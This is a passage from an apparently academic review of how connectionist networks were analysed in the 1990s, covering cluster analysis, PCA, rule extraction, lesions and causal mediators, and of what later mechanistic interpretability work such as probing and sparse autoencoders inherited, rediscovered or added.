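Unit C perfectly predicts number, but the network doesn't use it, so removing it doesn't change the network's output. C would still determine the first division in a cluster tree. The two plural states are 2.83 apart and the two past-tense states are 3.46 apart, so the tree divides by number first. Without C, both distances are 2.83, which gives no basis for dividing by number first.

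Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

The network uses both A and B, but neither unit has a separate function. Setting A to 0 reduces both outputs to zero for the plural past and the singular present, and leaves both correct for the other two forms. Lowering A and B together by 2 for the plural past changes the number output from 2 to −2 and leaves the tense output at 2. The network therefore does have a distinct part that carries number, but that part is a direction in the hidden space rather than a unit.

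Cluster analysis, principal component analysis (PCA), discriminant analysis and linear probes all work from recorded activations. On their own, they can show only that information is present, because recordings don't establish whether the network uses it. Bullinaria's plots along the output weights are stronger evidence, since those weights determine how the hidden state affects the output.

### What each method named and tested

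| Method | Parts it names | Where they are | Tests by intervention in the main 1990s studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster analysis | Groups of hidden states | Regions of the hidden space | None aimed at a particular group |
| PCA | Directions of high variance | Combinations of all the hidden units | None |
| Contribution analysis | Activations times output weights | Connections to the output | Calculated effects of removing connections |
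| M-of-N rules | Units and groups of similar weights | Units that mostly had names before training | Switching off groups of weights |
| TREPAN's trees | Regions of the input space | Nowhere inside the network | None possible |
| Extracted automata | States and transitions | Cells of the hidden space | None |
| Fixed points and eigenvalues | Directions in which states converge or spread | The recurrent weights taken together | Adjusting weights by hand |

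The M-of-N method comes closest to the mechanist standard. Its parts are identifiable units and connections, and the program checks whether a group of weights matters by switching it off. But KBANN had built most of those parts into the network, and the final rules describe a modified network with averaged weights and retrained biases.

Contributions are just as easy to locate. In a network with one hidden layer, the effect of removing a connection to the output can be calculated directly, so there is no doubt that the network uses that connection. However, the result is a long list of connections that does not show what any hidden unit is for.

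Researchers could have tested an extracted automaton by moving the network's hidden state from one point in a cell of the hidden space to another. If the cell is really one state, the move should not affect the network's later answers. The two-unit network for repetitions of "10" would fail this test. Its state drifts within one cell after each repetition until the network wrongly rejects a string. If someone reset the state just before the last repetition to the point where it first entered the cell, the network would accept the string.

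### Networks whose parts have no separate functions

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson expected connectionist networks to be hard to decompose because their parts may not have separate functions. Every unit does the same simple thing, adding up its inputs and passing on a number, and what it contributes to the task depends on all the others. The network's behaviour still comes from its components and their connections, but the explanation lies mainly in how the system is organized. They called such behaviour emergent in this limited sense.

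Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a particular network is like this, and the answer can depend on which parts they try. Silencing A and then B in the made-up network would lead a researcher to conclude that number and tense had no separate parts, even though varying the right directions would reveal two parts that do not interact. A failed search among the units is therefore weak evidence that a network can't be decomposed.

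Van Gelder (1991), in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, argued that connectionists were often not looking for parts. A systematic explanation of a car engine describes parts such as the carburettor and cylinders, and how they work together. A dynamical explanation instead describes how quantities such as temperature and engine speed change and affect one another. These quantities are not parts: "You can remove the carburetor", van Gelder wrote, but not the r.p.m. His leading example from connectionism was Elman's use of PCA to plot a network's path through the hidden space as it read a sentence. On this view, Elman explained the network's predictions without decomposing it, and his explanation is valid without a further account of the mechanism.

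This fits Elman's analysis better than the language of parts does. But the contrast with the carburettor is weaker for an artificial network than for an engine. A researcher can't remove engine speed but can hold it at a chosen value, and a program can do the same for a network's state along any direction in the hidden space. A dynamical explanation can therefore make causal claims as testable as claims about parts. Elman could have shifted a state along the component that distinguished "boy" from "boys" and checked whether the predicted verb changed.

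### Built first and explained afterwards

In classical cognitive science, researchers often began with a competence theory, an abstract account of the solution to a problem, and then wrote a program that followed it. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, argued that connectionists reverse this order. They train a network until it works, then try to explain it by clustering its hidden states or damaging it to see what goes wrong.

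This means the explanation depends heavily on the analysis, because without it researchers have only a working network. In practice, the reversal was often incomplete, because researchers such as Elman already knew the grammar behind their data and used it to label the clusters.

McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. A network that reads words aloud as people do reproduces the facts that a theory of reading should explain. It may succeed because of the idea its designers wanted to test, or because of choices that the idea doesn't specify, such as the number of hidden units or the learning algorithm. Psychologists can learn little from the network's match with human behaviour until someone finds out which.

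Christopher Green made a similar objection in 1998. He took the units and connections to be the terms of the theory and complained that there were far too many of them, that most were optional, and that they corresponded to nothing in psychology. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green had misidentified the theory's terms. "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models", he wrote, and he argued that connectionists state their theories in terms of properties of whole networks.

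Goldsmith's example was David Plaut and Tim Shallice's research on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make both visual errors and errors of meaning. An earlier network had produced both kinds of error when damaged. Plaut and Shallice varied its layers, connections, training procedure and testing method, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. They concluded that the errors depended on a feature all the versions shared. Each had learned stable patterns of activity for word meanings, and activity that began close to one of these patterns settled into it.

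Comparing networks is a good answer to McCloskey's worry about arbitrary design choices, because it tests whether those choices matter. It doesn't require decomposing any of the networks. However, if all the networks share a property, comparing them can't show that the property is essential, because that would require a network without it.

Other connectionists also held that the theory lay in general principles. Seidenberg's *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) distinguished using networks to implement an existing theory from treating connectionism as a small set of principles that apply in many domains. As Goldsmith reports, the reading model that Mark Seidenberg built with James McClelland embodied specific claims. It had no stored entries for whole words, and it used a single process for regular words, exceptions and made-up words. Whether such claims are right does not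 depend on what the hidden units are doing.

Hanson and Burr (1990), in *What connectionist models learn*, argued that three general features alone were enough to build surprisingly powerful models: layers of connected units, rules for adjusting the connections during learning, and simple, uniform computing elements. Suppes (1990) objected in a commentary, *Problems of extension, representation and computational irreducibility*, that their concept of representation was vague. He wanted a formal account of which structures in a network correspond to which structures in the task.

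The replies defend connectionism as a way of developing psychological theories, but they largely leave open whether the analyses decomposed the networks. Goldsmith accepted this, writing that the aim of analysing a network was to find out how the basic nature of its internal representations contributes to behaviour that matters to psychologists, not to understand those representations for their own sake.

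### Whether representations explain anything

Researchers usually described a cluster or a direction as a representation of something, such as nouns or embedding depth. In *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?*, Ramsey (1997) argued that the standard reasons for regarding hidden units and weights as representations do not give the word any useful explanatory role, and that connectionist accounts of cognitive processes would lose nothing without it.

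In the trained XOR network, one can say that the hidden unit represents "neither input is on", but the weights and activations are enough to predict everything the network does without that description.

Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, made the related complaint that Clark and other supporters of connectionism made many claims about representation without explaining what they meant by it. He asked at what point in training a network begins to represent a pattern, whether it can do so by degrees, and when, if ever, it misrepresents one. These questions are hard to answer with cluster analysis. In the Reber grammar experiments, the hidden states for different positions of a letter moved apart gradually over hundreds of passes, and no single pass stands out as the point at which the network began to represent the position.

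One answer is to accept a very modest notion of representation. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, describes Paul and Patricia Churchland's idea of calibrational content, which belongs to any physical state that reliably indicates some feature of the surroundings. In this sense, a particular height of the alcohol in a thermometer has the content "0 °C". Clusters easily meet this standard, but so do unit C in the made-up network and the states of Kolen's untrained networks, which reliably indicated the last two letters. Clark expected cognitive science to come to explain representations instead of basing its explanations on them. He also thought it unrealistic to expect regions of a single network's activation space to correspond to the contents of everyday beliefs.

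Errors provide a better answer to Ramsey. Suppose that Elman's network sometimes predicted a plural verb after a singular subject, that its hidden state was on the plural side of the direction for number when it did, and that moving the state to the singular side corrected the verb. Saying that the network had misrepresented the subject as plural would then explain the error and predict how to fix it. It would also meet Stich's demand for cases of misrepresentation. Clusters alone can't provide such evidence, because a cluster tree doesn't show whether a misplaced state caused a wrong answer. In Bullinaria's reading network, for example, "give" was in the wrong cluster, but the network pronounced it correctly.

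### What lesions added

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers in the 1990s were not yet interested in causal methods based on interventions, because networks were often small or simple enough to understand directly. This is broadly true of cluster analysis and PCA, but it overlooks the many connectionists who damaged networks to model brain injuries. However, they mostly wanted to reproduce patients' errors and seldom used damage to test whether an analysis had found a real part of the network.

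In Bullinaria's damage experiments, the words closest to the boundary along the output weights were the first to go wrong, which supports the claim that the network used that direction. But the damage was spread over the whole network, so it couldn't show that a distinct part was responsible for exception words.

Even damage to one place can lead researchers to infer modules that do not exist. Neuropsychologists have often taken double dissociations, in which one injury impairs reading of one kind of word and spares another while a different injury does the reverse, as evidence of separate modules. But Plaut argued in 1995 that a connectionist network can show a double dissociation without being modular. Lesions can also fail to reveal a part that is there, as silencing A does in the made-up network.

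Wiles and Elman made the most telling intervention of the period when they adjusted a counting network's recurrent weights by hand, which let it handle much longer strings. Few changes make a network several times better, whereas almost any damage makes it worse, so the improvement strongly supports the view that the network counts by shrinking and stretching its state at matching rates. This mechanism belongs to the recurrent weights as a whole, not to a separate part.

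### Causal mediators

Mueller and colleagues provide a vocabulary for these tests. A mediator is anything between an input and an output through which the input has its effect, such as a unit, a layer or a direction. To measure its importance, a researcher runs the network on input x, changes the mediator z from its normal value z₁ to another value z₂, and compares some measure m of the output. The difference is the indirect effect:

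IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" means that the researcher sets the value directly and lets the rest of the network respond. For the plural past in the made-up network, the results are:

| Change | Indirect effect on number | Indirect effect on tense |
|---|---|---|
| C from 1 to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A from 2 to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A from 2 to 0 and B from 0 to −2 | 4 | 0 |

An effect above zero shows that the network uses the mediator. To show that a distinct part carries grammatical number, the researcher also needs to find no effect on tense, and should repeat the test on other inputs. The choice of mediator matters as much as the test. Researchers can try units one by one, but Mueller and colleagues point out that finding a direction that isn't aligned with any unit requires an additional tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder. Many researchers who used probes on later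 language models did not follow them with interventions, so, like those who had clustered hidden states, they had not shown that the network used what they found.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues showed with their small XOR network that an explanation can pass a causal test without being unique. They counted 85 circuits that computed XOR on their own, and these had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. They also tested two of the 56 possible XOR formulas they had listed and found 159 perfect matches between a formula and the network's responses to interventions.

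The number of possible explanations grew with the size of the network. In networks trained on single logic gates, increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

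Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network with spare units could contain two working copies. The circuit test also removes everything outside the circuit, so it shows what the circuit can do alone rather than what it does in the intact network. The two different algorithms that both passed the intervention test perfectly are harder to reconcile.

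In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate. They suggest that researchers who only need to predict or control a network could accept several explanations. Those who want a unique one need stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's internal states and giving a causal reason for leaving any component out.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose criteria of this stricter kind. They divide both the network and its explanation into the same number of steps and require four things, each on nearly all inputs:

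1. After each step, the explanation so far gives the same intermediate result as the network.
2. Each step of the explanation, given the network's own previous result, produces the network's next one.
3. Replacing the network's first few steps with those of the explanation leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

Checking steps one at a time is not enough, because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 2 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation can be wrong on 20 per cent.

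This test cannot be applied to a decision tree from TREPAN, because the tree has no steps to match with the network's. But decision trees can pass it if they describe components instead of the whole network. Palumbo and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to judge whether logical formulas could be true. Attention patterns were enough to interpret its first block of layers but not its second, so the researchers fitted decision trees to part of the second block's computation. They then checked the resulting explanation against the network step by step and found that it met all four requirements to a close approximation.

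## What later interpretability research inherited, rediscovered and added

Researchers now apply clustering, principal component analysis and decision trees to networks far larger than any from the 1990s, but not all of them learned these methods from connectionists. Citations help to separate inheritance from rediscovery, since researchers who credit an earlier method knew about it. A missing citation is weaker evidence, because researchers may have reached the idea independently or known the earlier work and left it out.

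### Why the methods lapsed

Mueller and colleagues attribute the decline of rule extraction to the growing size of networks. Larger networks took more rules to describe, until the lists and trees were too long to read, and in the 2000s researchers turned to visualization. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Craven and Shavlik were already complaining in 1999, when networks were still small, that rule extraction had too little impact. Size better explains why most researchers did not return to it when neural networks became popular again.

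That revival began with images. After AlexNet, an image classifier, was released in 2012, many groups studied the same few large networks, whereas earlier studies had usually each built their own. A popular tool was the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The simplest version calculates how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, but it doesn't explain what the hidden units in between do.

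Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, connect this preference to what networks were used for. People who use a classifier mostly want to know why it gave a particular answer. Once researchers had general-purpose language models, they wanted to know what the models had learned, which was also Elman's question.

### Hidden states return to language research

A few language researchers had returned to studying hidden states before then. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the source code of the Linux operating system. They plotted the activity of single memory cells along the text. One cell's activity started high on each line and decayed until the line ended, and other cells were active inside quotation marks or brackets. One quotation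 cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100.

Karpathy and colleagues believed they were the first to study an LSTM's representations on real data. They may have been, but Elman had plotted hidden activity to study agreement 24 years earlier, and they cited neither him nor any other 1990s analysis of hidden units. They also compared recurrent networks with statistical models, one of the comparisons that Tiňo and colleagues had recommended, again without citing them. On *War and Peace*, their best recurrent network had an average error of 1.077, against 1.195 for a statistical model that used the previous 20 characters.

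*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for exploring such networks. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds the units whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large text for other passages that activate the same units. This resembles a cluster analysis that starts from one example, but Strobelt and colleagues say they were inspired by research on image networks.

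Other researchers did know the earlier work. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), by Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg, cites three of Elman's papers and also studies agreement. The network read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. An SRN with the same number of hidden units made about twice as many errors as the LSTM. The first principal component of the LSTM's 50-dimensional word vectors separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly. Elman had found embedding depth only on component 11, but this network's only task was to predict number, so one would expect number to dominate.

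Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, reached the limits of plotting with only 15 hidden units. Their recurrent network read arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and had to give the result. Plots of single units offered hints but no overall account. The researchers therefore wrote down two procedures that the network might be following:

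- The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished results. After reading the 3, it holds 2 − 3 = −1.
- The cumulative procedure keeps a running total and changes signs as the brackets require. After reading the 3, it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

They then trained linear models, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each procedure's values from the hidden states. For expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. The fit was poor for expressions whose brackets are concentrated on the right, so the network only roughly followed the cumulative procedure.

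Hupkes and colleagues credit Elman with the simple recurrent network but don't cite his 1991 paper using principal component analysis. One of their complaints is that plots miss information spread over several units. This is true of plots of single units, but Elman's components combined all the units. However, his method would not have tested step by step whether a network followed a given procedure.

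Researchers now usually call such classifiers probes. Belinkov and Glass (2018) acknowledge the connectionists most clearly, in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. They credit Elman with plotting activations over time, clustering words by hidden state and projecting states onto informative dimensions, and they call these methods "still relevant today". They also describe a translation network in which a classifier could identify the tense from the sentence vectors about 90 per cent of the time, although only 79 per cent of the translations had the right tense. Belinkov (2021) later reviewed probing's shortcomings at more length in *Probing Classifiers*.

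Research on extracting automata had the most continuity. C. Lee Giles, who helped develop the grid method in 1992, also co-wrote the 2017 evaluation by Wang and colleagues. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) and *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) both cite the 1993 paper by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth on self-clustering networks. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) tests the old assumption that hidden states cluster by automaton state, using more types of network and more clustering methods than earlier studies.

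Papers on the newer methods described in earlier sections are just as inconsistent in citing earlier work. Friedman and colleagues cite the older research on rule extraction, but Heap and colleagues don't cite Kolen, and the papers on direct logit attribution don't cite Sanger.

### The dispute over credit

Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have complained that newcomers were repeating their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the quarrel to two communities that grew up separately. NLP researchers had been analysing neural language models since about 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. In 2020 Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research on image networks, to distinguish it from saliency maps. The Circuits project he helped start turned to language models in 2021. Many who joined this second community came from outside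 the field because they worried about the risks of AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, and their guides often began with work from 2021 or 2022.

Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research, and Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had used it in 2020.

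The complaints seem fair, but the language researchers also overlooked earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of language interpretability starts in 2016, and their reference list includes neither Elman nor any 1990s work on rule extraction.

### What recent histories credit

Mueller and colleagues give connectionists the most credit. They say the 1986 backpropagation paper is arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, because Rumelhart and his co-authors inspected the trained weights to see how the network solved its task. They also cite Elman's analyses and Craven and Shavlik's decision trees.

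By contrast, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace the field to research on image models and count publications only from 2015. They chose that date after searching databases for phrases such as "explainable artificial intelligence". Connectionists wrote about "hidden units" and "rule extraction", so such a search would miss most of their papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge that relevant authors may not use the current name. They take their definition of a mechanism from Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, so their history includes more of the philosophy than of the experiments.

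*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) mainly reviews work since 2018. According to its heading, the historical section begins with rule-based methods, but it actually starts with saliency maps and similar explanations of single predictions. The review also discusses systems that translate a network's representations into logical rules, as Towell and Shavlik aimed to do in the early 1990s.

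*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review whose co-authors include Saphra, traces the history furthest back, to 1969, and includes Elman's PCA and the automata of Giles and Omlin. Barez and colleagues write that SAEs build directly on earlier research, but they claim only a resemblance for recent work on circuits, which they say "resonates" with automata extraction. Their history leaves out the M-of-N method and TREPAN.

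### More directions than units

The main technical addition since the 1990s is the use of more directions than there are units. This matters if a network stores more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition, because no rotation of the axes can then give every feature its own axis. One result of superposition is that a single unit responds to several unrelated things.

Suppose that two hidden units have to store three features, A, B and C. The network can point them in three directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and add up the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, multiply the state by its direction and add up the results:

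| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive readings alone identify the right features in every row except the last, where the three directions cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if few features are present at once. Spaces with more dimensions have room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so features interfere much less than they do here.

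The older methods cannot recover this code. Unit 1 responds to all three features, so examining it alone cannot isolate any of them. The two principal components are at right angles, so only one of them can line up with a feature. If the features are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so the choice of components is arbitrary. Cluster analysis would find a group for each combination of features instead of identifying the individual features. With 100 features, three present at a time, there would be 161,700 groups.

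An SAE looks for the directions themselves. With x for the activations, it calculates

f = max(0, E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

where E and D are tables of weights, b and c are biases, f lists how active each latent is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total of f, which keeps most latents at zero. With the three directions above in both tables and no biases, the SAE reconstructs A, B or C perfectly. For A and B together, it finds the right features but at half strength.

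Networks were already storing many items in few units in 1985, when the copying network of Rumelhart and colleagues represented eight inputs with three hidden units. Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics of SAEs to sparse coding, a method that Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996. Terrence Sejnowski, one of the creators of NETtalk, published on sparse coding in 2000. None of the 1990s studies described above used it on a trained network's hidden states, so the method behind SAEs came from a neighbouring field.

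Even a very large set of directions may be the wrong way to divide up a model's representations. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the units that influence a model's behaviour are, in at least many cases, products of two vectors, one for a filler (such as the word "boy") and one for its role (such as subject). With 100 words and 10 roles, an SAE might need 1,000 directions to cover every pair, whereas 110 vectors and a rule for multiplying them would be enough. This idea does come from connectionism, where Paul Smolensky proposed it in 1990 as a way for networks to represent grammatical structure.

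### Routine interventions and automatic labels

Connectionists often damaged networks, but they seldom set a chosen direction in the hidden state to a chosen value. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, including Hupkes and Zuidema, did this with a network that had to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained a diagnostic classifier to read the subject's number from the hidden state, and when the classifier's answer was wrong, they adjusted the state to correct the answer. The network's agreement improved and the effect lasted for the rest of the sentence, which is good evidence that the network used this information. Belinkov and Glass point out that the researchers did not report whether the change worsened the network's other predictions.

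In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used interventions to score how important individual neurons and attention heads were. Software has since made such experiments routine. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a free library by Nanda that can record, change or replace a language model's activations while it runs, so researchers don't have to write new code for every model.

Labelling has changed because there is much more to label. Elman could read a tree of 29 words himself. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had 73,728 latents, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need about three years of full-time work. An earlier method for image networks used pictures in which people had already marked the concepts, and a program matched each neuron to the concepts that activated it. This method could find only the concepts people had marked. Language models can now write an explanation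 for any latent and test it on new text, but they also write accurate explanations for latents from untrained networks.
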